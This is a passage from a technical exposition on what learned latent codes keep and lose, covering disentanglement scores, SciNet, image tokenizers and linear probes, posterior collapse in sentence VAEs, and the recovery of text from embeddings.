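The mutual information $I(x;z)$ measures how much information a code contains about its picture. The other term compares $q(z)$, the pooled distribution of all the codes, with the standard normal $p(z)$, whose coordinates are independent. Raising β therefore limits the information in the code and pushes the latent numbers towards independence. Designers mostly expected this independence to separate the factors, but the evidence in the previous section suggests that the encoder's untilted clouds separate them instead.

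*A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) compared the β-VAE with five variants. FactorVAE and β-TCVAE add a penalty only on the dependence between latent numbers, so that the code can keep more information about the picture. Two versions of DIP-VAE push the covariances between latent numbers towards zero. AnnealedVAE starts with almost no capacity and gradually allows more, so that factors will ideally enter the code one at a time, starting with the one that reduces reconstruction error most.

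### Scoring a code against the factors

The mutual information gap (MIG) measures whether each factor has a latent number to itself. For a factor $v_k$, the analyst computes how many bits of uncertainty about the factor each latent number removes. The analyst then subtracts the second-highest value from the highest, divides by the factor's entropy $H(v_k)$ (the total uncertainty to remove), and averages over the $K$ factors:

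$$\text{MIG} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{I(z_{\text{best}}; v_k) - I(z_{\text{second}}; v_k)}{H(v_k)}.$$

The table gives made-up values, in bits, for three dSprites factors and three latent numbers. Size has 6 equally common values, so its entropy is 2.58 bits, while each position coordinate has 32 equally common values and an entropy of 5 bits.

| Factor | Entropy | $z_1$ | $z_2$ | $z_3$ | Gap | Gap ÷ entropy |
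|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 2.58 | 2.10 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 1.94 | 0.75 |
| Horizontal position | 5.00 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Vertical position | 5.00 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.03 |

The MIG is the average of the last column, 0.27. Size is easy to find in $z_1$, but $z_2$ and $z_3$ each contain information about both positions, as they would if the model's axes were close to the diagonals of the frame. A low MIG doesn't mean that the code lacks information about the factors, since a linear probe that uses $z_2$ and $z_3$ together might still recover both positions very well.

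A high MIG can also be misleading because it doesn't rule out one latent number encoding several factors. Suppose one latent number took a different value for each of the 18 combinations of shape and size, and no other number carried information about either. Both factors would have the highest possible gap, but varying that number would change shape and size together.

The DCI disentanglement score penalises this kind of sharing. DCI stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness, and each has its own score. The disentanglement score is calculated in four steps.

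1. Train a predictor for each factor on the codes, and record how heavily it relies on each latent number. Locatello and colleagues used gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees.
2. For each latent number, turn its importances for the $K$ factors into shares that add up to 1.
3. Subtract the entropy of these shares from 1, with logarithms to base $K$. With three factors, a latent number that matters for only one scores 1, a number that matters equally for two scores 0.37, and a number that matters equally for all three scores 0.
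4. Average over the latent numbers, giving more weight to those with greater total importance.

With five factors, a latent number that encodes both shape and size would have a DCI disentanglement score of 0.57 if it were equally important for predicting each. Repeating size in three latent numbers that track nothing else would not lower a code's DCI disentanglement, but the MIG for size would be close to zero.

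On dSprites, MIG and DCI rank models in mostly the same order. But Locatello and colleagues also show two Shapes3D models whose traversals look about equally clean, and the two scores rank these in opposite orders. The first model has the higher MIG (0.66 versus 0.33), while the second has the higher DCI score (0.94 versus 0.77).

### The effect of the random seed

The comparison covered six methods on eight data sets, with six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds for each method, for a total of 14,400 training runs. The seed determines random choices such as the network's starting weights. Every model had the same architecture and ten latent numbers. Besides dSprites and Shapes3D, the data included photographs of a robot arm and versions of dSprites with random colours, noisy backgrounds or patches of Munch's *The Scream* behind the shape.

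The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in the scores on average. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the remaining 41% came from the random seed. A model with a poor setting and a lucky seed often scored higher than one with a good setting and an unlucky seed. A clean traversal from a single trained model is therefore weak evidence for the method that produced it, especially if researchers picked that model from several they had trained.

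Lucky runs are also hard to recognise without labels. Locatello and colleagues found no penalty strength that worked well across data sets, and no clear pattern linking the disentanglement scores to quantities available without labels, such as the reconstruction error or the size of the penalty. They also chose settings on one labelled data set and compared them with random settings. On the same data set, with the same score and a new seed, the chosen setting did at least as well as a random one in 81.9% of trials. This fell to 59.6% on a different data set, and to 52.7% when the score changed too. Even with a well-chosen setting, the user still has to tell good seeds from bad ones.

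The training losses had much of their intended effect. As the β-VAE's penalty grew, codes sampled from the encoder's distributions became less correlated, but the means of those distributions, which most people use as the code, often became more correlated. One possible reason is that a latent variable the model has stopped using still has a mean that varies slightly from picture to picture. The measure of correlation ignores scale, so it counts these small variations as much as large ones.

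One argument for disentangled codes is that later tasks should need fewer training examples. In the 2019 version of the study, Locatello and colleagues tested this by training predictors to recover the factors from each code. They divided the accuracy after 100 examples by the accuracy after 10,000, so a model that reached 40% and then 80% would get a ratio of 0.5. Codes with higher disentanglement scores did not reliably have higher ratios. This is somewhat surprising for the boosted trees, which split on one latent number at a time and so ought to benefit from axes aligned with the factors.

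Accuracy rose with most scores on the dSprites variants and to some degree on Shapes3D, but some scores may partly measure how much information a code holds. Locatello and colleagues also warn that few of their models were well disentangled, so better models might show a benefit. They did not test whether people could read the codes, which Ross and colleagues later did.

The study shifted attention from designing new penalties to the conditions under which any penalty could work. It recommended that researchers state their inductive biases and any use of labels, and test on several data sets.

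### Scores since 2025

In 2025, Barin Pacela and colleagues followed a similar procedure with Cliff, a method based on their theorem about sharp edges in the distribution of the factors. Cliff adds terms to the β-VAE's loss that reward steep changes in the density of each latent number, at places that don't depend on the other numbers. On Shapes3D it reached a DCI disentanglement score of 80.3 out of 100, compared with 69.7 for the plain β-VAE and 70.6 for another method that encourages all combinations of latent values to occur. Standard errors ranged from 2.6 to 4.8 points.

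Barin Pacela and colleagues chose the settings for all three methods using the DCI score, which requires labels for the true factors. The results therefore show roughly what each method can reach when the factors are already known. A user with unlabelled photographs could not choose settings this way.

They also tested Cliff on pictures of two balls, sampling the balls' coordinates from a density with the sharp edges the theorem requires. The average correlation between the true coordinates and the matching latent numbers was 0.71, compared with 0.61 and 0.38 for two other methods. Recovery was far from complete even on data made to satisfy the assumption. The ordinary VAEs that Simon and colleagues trained in 2026 also scored low, but on the MIG, which is not comparable with the DCI score.

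### Physical variables and the questions that select them

Physics experiments also have known factors, because textbooks name the variables that describe a pendulum or an orbit. *Discovering physical concepts with neural networks* (Iten, Metger and colleagues, 2018) introduced SciNet, an autoencoder-like network trained on simulated experiments. Its encoder compresses an observation into a few latent numbers, and its decoder receives these numbers and a question. Training rewards correct answers instead of a faithful reconstruction of the observation, so the latent numbers need to hold only the information required to answer the questions.

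SciNet took 50 positions of a damped pendulum over five seconds and predicted its position at a given time up to ten seconds after the start. The simulator varied the spring constant and the damping, and kept the mass, amplitude and starting phase fixed. After training, one of SciNet's three latent numbers followed the damping almost linearly, another followed the spring constant, and the third stayed nearly constant. The predicted positions were off by less than 2% of the amplitude.

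This code is about as readable as a code can be, but the experimenters chose conditions that helped make it so. They varied exactly two parameters, independently of each other, and used a β-VAE penalty that favours independent latent variables. Iten and colleagues say their results depend on uncorrelated sampling and that correlated parameters would need further criteria.

The questions mattered more in a simulated collision. A free particle strikes a body that rotates on a rod, and the observation shows both before the impact. The question gives the free particle's path after the impact, and SciNet must predict where the rotating body will be at a later time. Because total angular momentum is conserved, it is the only information SciNet needs from the observation. SciNet had a single latent number, which came to track the total angular momentum. One number would not have been enough if some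 questions had also required the free particle's original speed.

In another test, SciNet received the directions of the Sun and Mars as seen from Earth and had to predict them for later weeks. Iten and colleagues let the two latent numbers change only by a constant amount each week. A planet on a circular orbit moves through the same angle every week as seen from the Sun, whereas Mars sometimes appears to move backwards as seen from Earth. After training, the latent numbers encoded combinations of the angles seen from the Sun, although the training data contained only angles seen from Earth.

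SciNet's apparent rediscovery of Copernicus's model owes much to the rule about constant steps. That rule still allowed a latent number to mix the two planets' angles. If Earth's angle and Mars's angle each grow by a constant at every step, so does any weighted sum of the two, and SciNet stored such sums instead of one planet's angle in each latent number.

The number of latent variables a model needs can also indicate how many independent quantities its task involves. Iten and colleagues proved that if answering the questions requires $n$ independent quantities, a smooth decoder needs at least $n$ latent variables. (Without smoothness, a single real number could hold all of them in its digits.) When they trained SciNet to predict measurements on quantum bits, the error dropped once the model had two latent variables for one quantum bit and six for two, as quantum theory predicts. When the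 input measurements were too limited to determine the state, the error stayed high however many latent variables SciNet had.

### Variables that people could count but not name

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data*, worked from video without choosing the parameters in advance. Each frame held 49,152 pixel values. They trained a network to predict the next two frames from the previous two, since a single frame doesn't show how fast anything moves. The network's bottleneck had 64 or 8,192 latent variables, many more than the physical system needed, but training failed when they shrank it directly to the right size.

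They therefore estimated the number of variables from the geometry of the codes. The number of neighbours within a small distance $r$ of a code grows roughly as $r^d$, where $d$ is the number of directions in which the codes can vary. For example, if doubling the distance raises the count from 10 neighbours to 160, $d$ is 4. A second autoencoder then compressed each long code to $d$ numbers.

A double pendulum has four state variables, the angle and angular velocity of each arm. Chen and colleagues' programme estimated 4.7, according to Columbia's own account of the work (Columbia Engineering, 2022). They rounded to the nearest even number, because positions and velocities come in pairs, and got the correct answer, 4. Ordinary rounding would have given 5, so the count relied on some knowledge of physics. The programme also counted 8 variables for an inflatable "air dancer", 8 for a lava lamp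 and 24 for a fire, but nobody knows the true numbers for these systems.

The researchers had much less success identifying what the variables represented. Two of the double pendulum's four variables corresponded loosely to the angles of the arms. The researchers compared the other two with velocities, energies and various combinations, but found no match. Columbia Engineering reports that each time the program was restarted, it found the same number of variables, but the variables themselves were different.

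Chen and colleagues trained a small five-layer network to predict the familiar quantities from the four learned variables, and it approximately recovered quantities that the researchers could not find by inspecting the variables. Its error was about 10 degrees for both arm angles, compared with about 17 degrees when using four principal components of the 64-number codes. For the angular velocities, the errors were 88 and 127 degrees per second with the learned variables, compared with 197 and 322 with the principal components.

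A plausible reason for the difference from SciNet's pendulum is that Chen and colleagues trained the second autoencoder only to minimise squared error, which does not favour angles and velocities over a reversible mixture of them. *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* (2024) keeps the two-stage design but aims for variables that preserve the smoothness of the system's motion. This excludes variables that change abruptly, though presumably many smooth mixtures remain.

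### When nobody knows the factors

When the factors are unknown, an analyst can't compute a score but can still train the model several times and check which results recur, as the variable count did for the double pendulum. A direction that appears in only one run out of ten is hard to defend as a property of the data. But agreement between runs is not conclusive, because they share the same built-in biases, such as the VAE's tendency towards perpendicular effects.

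Another option is to make the code so small that people can inspect all of it. Martinez and Williams (2026), in *Quasi Monte Carlo Methods Enable Extremely Low-Dimensional Deep Generative Models*, trained models with only two latent numbers, so that the latent space is itself a flat map and needs no later projection. Their quasi-Monte Carlo latent variable model has no encoder. It covers the map with an evenly spaced grid of points $z_1, \dots, z_m$, decodes every point, and raises the average probability that the decoder gives to each training picture:

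$$\log p(x) \approx \log\left[\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} p(x \mid z_j)\right].$$

The grid shifts at random during training so that the model doesn't adapt to particular points. This approach is practical only for very short codes, because 80 points per axis make 6,400 points in two dimensions but about 41 million in four. On handwritten digits, faces, birdsong and gerbil calls, models trained this way outperformed VAEs with two latent numbers, partly because the VAE's encoder often placed its cloud of probable codes badly. VAEs with longer codes often outperformed the grid-trained models, most clearly on faces.

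Martinez and Williams then tested the method on Shapes3D, a dataset with six known factors. Their model had to represent all six with two latent numbers. The colours of the wall, floor and object, which account for most of the pixel variation, changed smoothly across the map. Shape, size and viewing angle formed patterns that were harder to follow. Someone looking at the map without the labels might have concluded that the data had only three factors.

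Martinez and Williams warn that two axes cannot linearly separate more than two factors. If two factors can be read along different directions of the map, their values determine a point, so any third linear reading is a fixed combination of the first two and cannot vary independently. Additional factors must appear as curved or repeating patterns, or disappear from the map. The same limit applies to any two-dimensional picture, including projections of larger codes. Martinez and Williams add that the best map is generally not unique.

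Because the model has a decoder, an analyst can check whether the output changes suddenly at a gap between clusters. For handwritten digits, the decoded image changed rapidly at the gaps. The map of Shapes3D had neither clear clusters nor places where the image changed rapidly, which is correct because all the factors in that dataset except shape vary continuously.

Martinez and Williams used the same check on gerbil calls, where the number of call types is unsettled. On the map, the calls seemed to form broad low, middle and high groups. Many of the finer clusters had no sharp boundary between them, and the decoder could move smoothly from one to the next, so they may be parts of a continuous range rather than separate types.

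## Measurements of what image and text codes keep and lose

A bottleneck keeps the information that most lowers the training loss, which may not be what a person finds meaningful in a picture or sentence. For example, the two-dimensional map of Shapes3D showed colours more clearly than shape.

Squared pixel error can penalize a slight change in brightness more than the loss of a small object. Take a greyscale photograph of a football match, 256 by 256 pixels, with brightness running from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The ball covers 8 × 8 = 64 pixels and differs from the grass by 0.5, so a rebuilt picture without the ball has an error of 64 × 0.5² = 16. A rebuilt picture that includes the ball but makes the other 65,472 pixels too bright by 0.02 has an error of 65,472 × 0.02² ≈ 26. Most viewers would notice the missing ball and overlook the change in brightness. But if photographs vary this much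 in both respects, an encoder with room for one more number reduces the squared error more by storing the brightness. The ball would also need two numbers for its position.

What a code keeps depends on the loss used to train it. In SciNet's collision experiment, one latent number held the angular momentum because the questions the network had to answer required nothing else. For photographs and text, nobody can list all the questions in advance, so researchers measure afterwards what a code retains, usually by training linear probes on it or trying to rebuild the input from it.

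### Training an image compressor

Chen, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *AlignTok*, describe the usual way to train the compressor for latent diffusion. The encoder turns a picture of height $H$ and width $W$ into a grid of $H/f$ by $W/f$ cells with $d$ numbers in each. The original compressor of Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, has $f = 8$ and $d = 4$. A 256 × 256 colour picture becomes a 32 × 32 × 4 grid, or 4,096 numbers instead of 196,608. Training lowers a sum of four terms:

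$$\text{loss} = |x - \hat{x}| + w_p\,L_{\text{perceptual}} + w_g\,L_{\text{adversarial}} + w_k\,L_{\text{KL}}.$$

The first term adds up the absolute pixel differences between the picture $x$ and its reconstruction $\hat{x}$. The perceptual term runs both pictures through a pretrained recognition network and compares the activations, so it tolerates small shifts better than a pixel-by-pixel comparison does. The adversarial term uses a discriminator, as in a GAN, to penalise reconstructions that look unlike real pictures. The last term is the VAE's penalty, usually with a very small weight. For example, *RecTok* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives it a weight of one millionth, compared with 1 for the reconstruction term. At that weight, the size of the grid probably limits the code much more than the penalty does.

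The first three terms affect the encoder only through the decoder, so, as Chen and colleagues point out, the structure of the latent space is largely a by-product of reconstruction.

The code resembles a shrunken picture. The encoder applies the same small filters everywhere, so each cell depends mainly on nearby pixels, and moving an object eight pixels to the right moves its trace in the code by about one cell. The decoder uses the four numbers in each cell to help redraw a patch of 8 × 8 pixels, so those numbers describe things like colour, brightness and edges. A dog is a pattern across many cells, much as it is a pattern across many pixels in the photograph, and no single cell has a number for "dog".

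Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic One-Dimensional Tokenizer for Image Reconstruction and Generation*, attribute this emphasis on local texture to both the pixel losses and the fixed grid. Their compressor produces a sequence in which no position corresponds to a place in the picture. They also add a loss that ties the code to a pretrained image-and-text model, and they first train the decoder as a diffusion model. Because the compressor combines all these changes, good results cannot show how much the grid matters.

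Researchers measure the lost detail in two main ways. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) is $10\log_{10}(1/\text{MSE})$ decibels, where MSE is the mean squared pixel error on a scale from 0 to 1. Stable Diffusion's compressor reaches 26.9 decibels, which corresponds to a typical pixel error of 4.5% of the brightness range. The Fréchet inception distance (FID), for which lower is better, compares two sets of pictures using the mean and covariance of a recognition network's activations on each set. Reconstruction FID compares originals with rebuilt pictures, and generation FID compares real pictures with newly generated ones. A rebuilt picture of a lawn with every blade of grass in the wrong place could have a poor PSNR and still contribute to a good FID.

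### Reading the object class from a code

Most probes of image codes use ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, where random guessing is right 0.1% of the time. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025) report in *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* that a linear probe on Stable Diffusion's codes named the right category for 8.0% of pictures. Linear probes on the outputs of three pretrained vision models reached 68.0% with MAE, which learns by filling in hidden parts of pictures; 79.1% with SigLIP 2, which learns from pictures and their captions; and 84.5% with DINOv2, which learns without labels or captions.

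Zheng and colleagues then used these vision models as encoders. Their representation autoencoder keeps the pretrained encoder fixed and trains only a decoder, which turns the encoder's codes back into pixels. A diffusion network then generates new codes of the same kind.

The gap between 8.0% and 84.5% is partly due to the size of the codes, because a representation autoencoder doesn't compress at all. DINOv2 describes each of 256 patches with 768 numbers, a total of 196,608, which is also the number of pixel values in the picture. But the larger code preserves less fine detail. In *Beyond the Last Layer*, Zhu, Bai and colleagues (2026) list a PSNR of 18.8 decibels for the DINOv2 version, a typical pixel error of about 11%. Its reconstruction FID is still slightly better than that of Stable Diffusion's compressor (0.57 versus 0.61), so the rebuilt pictures look natural as a set even though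 they differ from their originals. Zhu and colleagues attribute the loss to using only the encoder's last layer, by which point successive layers have diluted textures and edges. When they combined all the layers and retrained the decoder, the PSNR rose to 24.3.

Chen and colleagues make a fairer comparison, in which every code is a 16 × 16 × 32 grid. A plain VAE scored 6.0% on the probe. VA-VAE, which adds a loss that pulls the code towards DINOv2's features, scored 23.0%, or 33.6% with a different encoder architecture. AlignTok scored 35.1%. The plain VAE, the standard VA-VAE and AlignTok had almost equal reconstruction FIDs, between 0.26 and 0.28. Codes of the same size that reconstruct images about equally well can therefore differ almost sixfold in how accurately a linear probe predicts the class from them.

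AlignTok's training also shows what reconstruction does to a code that starts out semantic, in the sense that object categories are easy to read from it. Chen and colleagues first kept a DINOv2 encoder fixed and trained a small adapter to squeeze its output into 32 numbers per cell, along with a decoder. Then they let the encoder change too, in order to recover fine detail. An extra term, which they call the semantic preservation loss, penalised the squared distance between the new code and the code from the first stage. They varied its weight:

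| Weight of the extra term | PSNR (decibels) | Probe accuracy | Generation FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26.29 | 9.5% | 3.05 |
| 1 | 25.62 | 35.1% | 2.19 |
| 5 | 23.70 | 40.6% | 2.48 |
| 10 | 22.63 | 40.9% | 2.59 |

Without the extra term, the code lost most of the structure it had inherited, because the reconstruction loss did not reward keeping categories easy to read. This comes close to directly demonstrating the principle about bottlenecks.

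The code probably still contains the category, despite the linear probe's score of 9.5%. The pictures rebuilt from this code are closer to the originals, pixel for pixel, than those in any other row, and a person could presumably name the animal in most of them. The decoder followed by a good image classifier is also a predictor of the category from the code, though a far more complicated one than a linear probe. Training removed the simple format that a linear probe needs. The same applies to the 8.0% from Stable Diffusion's codes.

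Scores from different papers are also hard to compare. Shi and colleagues measured 55.4% on a version of RecTok with 128 numbers per cell. In *AffineTok*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested RecTok codes of the same width and got 62.3% when they averaged the cells before fitting the probe and 58.2% when they gave the probe all the cells side by side. Averaging discards the layout, but it may have scored higher because the probe didn't have to learn separately what a dog looks like in each of 256 places.

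The largest discrepancy comes from *WithinVAE* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Its baseline, trained only to reconstruct, scored 66.8%, roughly ten times the figure for plain VAEs elsewhere. The baseline uses a large transformer to encode a picture as a sequence of 256 tokens instead of a grid, and it starts from the weights of an earlier sequence-based compressor. Ji and colleagues also averaged the tokens before probing. Any of these could contribute to the difference, so the low scores of Stable Diffusion's compressor are not a general property of codes trained on reconstruction.

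A probe on clean codes may also miss what matters for generation, because a diffusion network trains on codes mixed with noise, $x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,\epsilon$, where $x_0$ is the clean code and $\epsilon$ is random noise. Shi and colleagues probed several compressors at $t = 0.5$, halfway to pure noise, and found that probe accuracy dropped sharply, even for compressors whose clean codes scored well. RecTok therefore trains its encoder so that a small network can recover a vision model's features from the noisy code as well.

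### Detail, semantics and ease of generation

Making a code more semantic usually reduces the detail it keeps. In RecTok's own comparison, adding all the semantic training to the baseline raised probe accuracy from 7.1% to 55.4% but lowered PSNR from 29.8 to 25.3 decibels. Generation improved, with FID falling from 12.07 to 2.27. *GuaVAE* (2026) tuned an existing VAE to make its codes easier to generate. Generation FID fell from 39.31 to 19.30, and PSNR fell from 28.92 to 27.70 decibels.

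*Making Reconstruction FID Predictive of Diffusion Generation FID* (2026), which covers 13 public VAEs, suggests why accurate reconstruction can make generation harder. A decoder rebuilds pictures most reliably when their codes are well separated. But a diffusion network tends to produce points between the codes it trained on, and if those codes are far apart, a point between them may not correspond to any sensible picture. Overlapping codes fill these gaps but make similar pictures harder to tell apart. The VAE's penalty was supposed to fix the same problem in the plain autoencoder, but it can't do much with a weight of one millionth.

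Detail and semantics conflict partly because they compete for space in the code. When Shi and colleagues widened RecTok's code from 16 to 128 numbers per cell, probe accuracy rose from 24.1% to 55.4% and PSNR from 22.8 to 25.3. Ji and colleagues improved both without widening the code. They trained the encoder to give similar outputs for different views of the same picture, using a slowly updated copy of the autoencoder as the teacher, and also masked some tokens and image patches. Probe accuracy rose from 66.8% to 71.9% and PSNR from 21.9 to 22.7. This semantic training did not use targets from a pretrained recognition model, although the perceptual term of the loss used one.

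WithinVAE's codes were harder to generate than those of RPiAE, a compressor built on a pretrained vision model, even though a probe could read the object class from them more accurately and they had a higher PSNR. Without guidance (a technique that strengthens the influence of the requested category), a diffusion network trained on WithinVAE's codes had a generation FID of 9.12, compared with the 2.25 reported for RPiAE. Ji and colleagues suspect that the distribution of the codes was a poor match for the generator.

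Measures of semantic structure can also disagree with one another. Singh, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *What matters for Representation Alignment*, studied a related technique that leaves the compressor unchanged and trains the diffusion network's activations to match those of a pretrained vision model. They tested 27 vision models as targets. A linear probe's accuracy at reading ImageNet categories from a target correlated only weakly with how much that target helped generation (0.26, ignoring sign). A measure of spatial structure, the average similarity between nearby image patches minus the average similarity between distant ones, correlated much more strongly (0.85).

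SAM2, a small model for outlining objects, scored 24.1% on the probe but was a better alignment target than a model that scored 82.8%. In a more controlled test, Singh and colleagues added a growing share of DINOv2's whole-picture summary to every patch. The probe score rose from 70.7% to 78.5%, but generation FID worsened from 19.2 to 25.4. The summary gives every patch information about the whole picture, but it also makes the patches of a dog and of the lawn behind it more alike. These results are about alignment targets and may not apply to the codes themselves.

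For codes, Yu and colleagues propose a measure based on points in between:

1. Encode a picture and find another picture with a nearby code.
2. Take the point halfway between the two codes and decode it.
3. Run both original pictures and the decoded one through a pretrained vision model.
4. Measure how far the decoded picture's features lie from the halfway point between the features of the two originals.

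Across 14 compressors, this distance had a correlation of 0.960 with generation FID. It is also relevant to interpreting latent spaces, because people looking at a map of codes tend to assume that a point between two pictures represents something between them in content, and a class probe doesn't test that assumption.

Developers have started to choose compressors by how well image generators train on their codes. To choose a VAE for the text-to-image model *Lens*, a Microsoft team trained small text-to-image models on 130 million images with different VAEs, rather than comparing the VAEs by reconstruction FID, which measures how well they reproduce a given picture. It picked the semantic VAE of FLUX.2, another image generator, because it gave the best pictures and the fastest training (*Lens*, 2026).

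Which information is worth keeping also depends on the task. In *Reconstruction or Semantics?*, Nilaksh, Jha and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict video of a robot arm from its actions, with six different encoders and an otherwise identical setup. The encoders trained on pixels did well on image fidelity, but the semantic encoders generally retained more information about which action the robot had taken and whether it had completed its task. When a robot-control program acted inside the predicted videos, two vision-language models judged it successful in 17% of trials with a standard VAE and 34% with V-JEPA 2.1, a semantic video encoder. One semantic encoder, however, scored slightly below the best pixel-trained one. The general pattern may arise partly because a gripper, like the football, covers few pixels.

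### Depth inside the diffusion network

An earlier experiment probed the generator instead of the code. Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023), in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, asked whether Stable Diffusion, which trains on flat images and captions, internally represents the depth of a scene. They generated pictures, used a separate depth-estimation model to label the apparent depth of each part of the scene, and trained linear probes to predict these labels from activations inside the denoising network. The probes could predict depth and also separate the main object from its background. Both properties became readable early in denoising, when a person would still see mostly noise.

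An image compressor does not need to represent depth separately, but a denoising network may well benefit from doing so, because the positions of objects have to be set early in the process. Someone who probed only the compressor's code for depth and found little could easily have concluded that Stable Diffusion had learned nothing about it, when that knowledge may have been in the denoising network. Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg also changed the denoising network's activations and found matching changes in the pictures, which is better evidence that the network uses depth information than a probe alone.

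The labels limit the result somewhat. Generated scenes have no ground-truth depth, so the probes learned to match another model's estimates, including its mistakes.

### Sentence codes that the decoder ignores

Text is a more extreme case because the decoder can write well even when the code holds no information. *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space* (Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues, 2016) describes a VAE for sentences whose decoder writes one word at a time.

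They also interpolated between pairs of sentences, moving from one sentence's code to the other's in small steps and decoding each point. The intermediate sentences were mostly grammatical and changed gradually in topic and structure, whereas those from a plain autoencoder often made no sense. However, the code did not keep the exact words. The sentence "we looked out at the setting sun" was decoded as "they were laughing at the same time", which has a similar length and form but a different topic.

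Smooth interpolation is also weaker evidence of an orderly code than it looks. A decoder that has learned English well can write a fluent sentence from almost any point, so fluency along the path may come more from the decoder than from the latent space. Gradual change in content along the path is better evidence of an orderly code.

Often the model barely used the code at all. This failure, known as posterior collapse, follows from the loss. The decoder predicts each word $x_t$ from the code $z$ and from all the words before it:

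$$\text{loss}(x) = -\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}, z) + D_{\text{KL}}\left(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\right),$$

with the first term averaged over random draws of $z$. Suppose that storing a sentence's topic would add 4 to the penalty. If the decoder had no other information, knowing the topic might make the words so much easier to predict that the first term would fall by 10. But after "The striker scored in the", the decoder already has a good idea of the topic. If the code then saves only 3, storing the topic raises the total by 1, and training pushes the encoder to drop it.

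The argument is exact for an ideal decoder, one that predicts every word as well as possible from the preceding words. The loss is an upper bound on $-\log p(x)$, so its average can never fall below the entropy of the text, the uncertainty that remains even with the best possible predictions. An ideal decoder reaches this minimum without any code, at zero penalty. An informative code could at best reduce the reconstruction loss by as much as it raises the penalty. Real decoders are not ideal, so a code could still help them, but at the start of training the codes are uninformative, and the decoder learns to predict words without them. The penalty meanwhile pulls every cloud towards the standard normal, and once all sentences have the same cloud, the code cannot improve the decoder's predictions.

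Bowman and colleagues measured the effect on newspaper text. With an ordinary decoder, the loss was about 101 per sentence, of which the penalty made up only 2. A language model with no code had a loss of 100. When they withheld the preceding words from the decoder, the penalty rose to 15 and the loss to 125, compared with a loss of 135 for a model that had neither the code nor the preceding words. Weakening the decoder made the code useful, but it also made the model much worse at predicting text.

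They also tried gentler remedies. One was to start training with a penalty weight of zero and raise it gradually, so that the decoder learns to use the code before the penalty becomes large. Another was to hide a random share of the preceding words from the decoder.

The VAE for dSprites is much less prone to total collapse because its decoder generates all the pixels at once. It can't use the left half of a square to place the right half, so it has to get the square's position from the code.

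After a collapse, a projection of the codes would show one round cloud with no clusters, however good the decoder is. An analyst who saw only this cloud might conclude that the model had learned nothing about language. But the decoder's weights store what it learned about grammar and which words go together, and it learned enough to predict text without the code. The analyst can detect the collapse by checking the size of the penalty, since a penalty near zero means the codes carry almost no information. Another check is a swap test, in which the analyst gives the decoder the code of a different sentence and sees whether its predictions change.

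### Text that only a machine can read back

Other codes hold nearly all of their input in a form no person could read. Search engines and chatbots often store documents as text embeddings, which are lists of several hundred or more numbers. The encoder that produces them is trained to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. It has no decoder of its own and isn't trained to preserve the exact wording.

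Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, trained a separate model to recover a text's wording from its embedding. The model makes a first guess and runs it through the encoder that produced the embedding. It compares the new embedding with the target, writes a corrected text, and repeats. The first guess was almost never exactly right. With up to 50 rounds of correction and a search over several candidate texts, the method recovered 92% of 32-token passages word for word. On clinical notes, it recovered 89% of patients' full names. Longer passages were harder, and the method exactly recovered only about 8% of texts of up to 128 tokens embedded with one of OpenAI's models.

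Training a model with a bottleneck preserves information that lowers the loss, but it removes other information only if space is short or something penalises keeping it. A 32-token passage is small compared with the capacity of several hundred numbers, and the encoder's loss evidently did not penalise traces of the wording enough to erase them.

In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) tested how much text one vector can hold. They kept a language model fixed and placed one vector in front of its input. For each passage, they adjusted the vector by gradient descent until the model reproduced the passage almost perfectly. The smallest model tested, with 160 million parameters, reproduced about 80 tokens, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters reproduced 1,568, or several pages of a book.

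Llama's vector has enough capacity to store 1,568 tokens. It has 4,096 numbers, which at 16 bits each makes 65,536 bits. The vocabulary contains about 128,000 tokens, so identifying one takes 17 bits, and identifying 1,568 takes fewer than 27,000. It is surprising, though, that an ordinary language model can recover so much from a kind of vector it never saw in training.

The decoder's knowledge also affects how much text a vector can hold. For sequences of random words, which the model cannot predict, the limit was only about half as long. Kuratov and colleagues found that the limit depends less on the length of a text than on how much uncertainty the vector has to remove. A decoder that predicts text well by itself needs less information from the code, which is also why the codes of sentence VAEs become empty.

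The researchers searched for each of these vectors individually instead of taking it from the model's own processing, so the vectors show what a model can decode but not how it normally stores text. A scatterplot of them would not show the words of the passages.

### Absent concepts and successful probes

A failed probe is poor evidence that a model lacks a concept. A generator that reliably draws a spaniel on request has learned something about spaniels, even if a probe on its compressor finds nothing. Stable Diffusion's compressor did keep the object category, but not in a form a linear probe could read. In a collapsed sentence VAE, the code is empty and the knowledge is in the decoder. An analyst who finds nothing can try a more powerful predictor, probe other parts of the model, or test whether the model's outputs depend on the concept.

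A more powerful predictor can score well by memorising its labels. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained probes to predict it from a language model's activations, which a probe can do only by memorising which word has which label. On the real task of identifying parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, a linear probe and a small neural network scored about the same, at 97.2% and 97.3%. On the random labels, the linear probe scored 26 points lower than on the real task, and the neural network only 4.5 points lower. The network's high score on parts of speech is therefore much weaker evidence of what the activations contain, since it could learn almost any labelling of the words.

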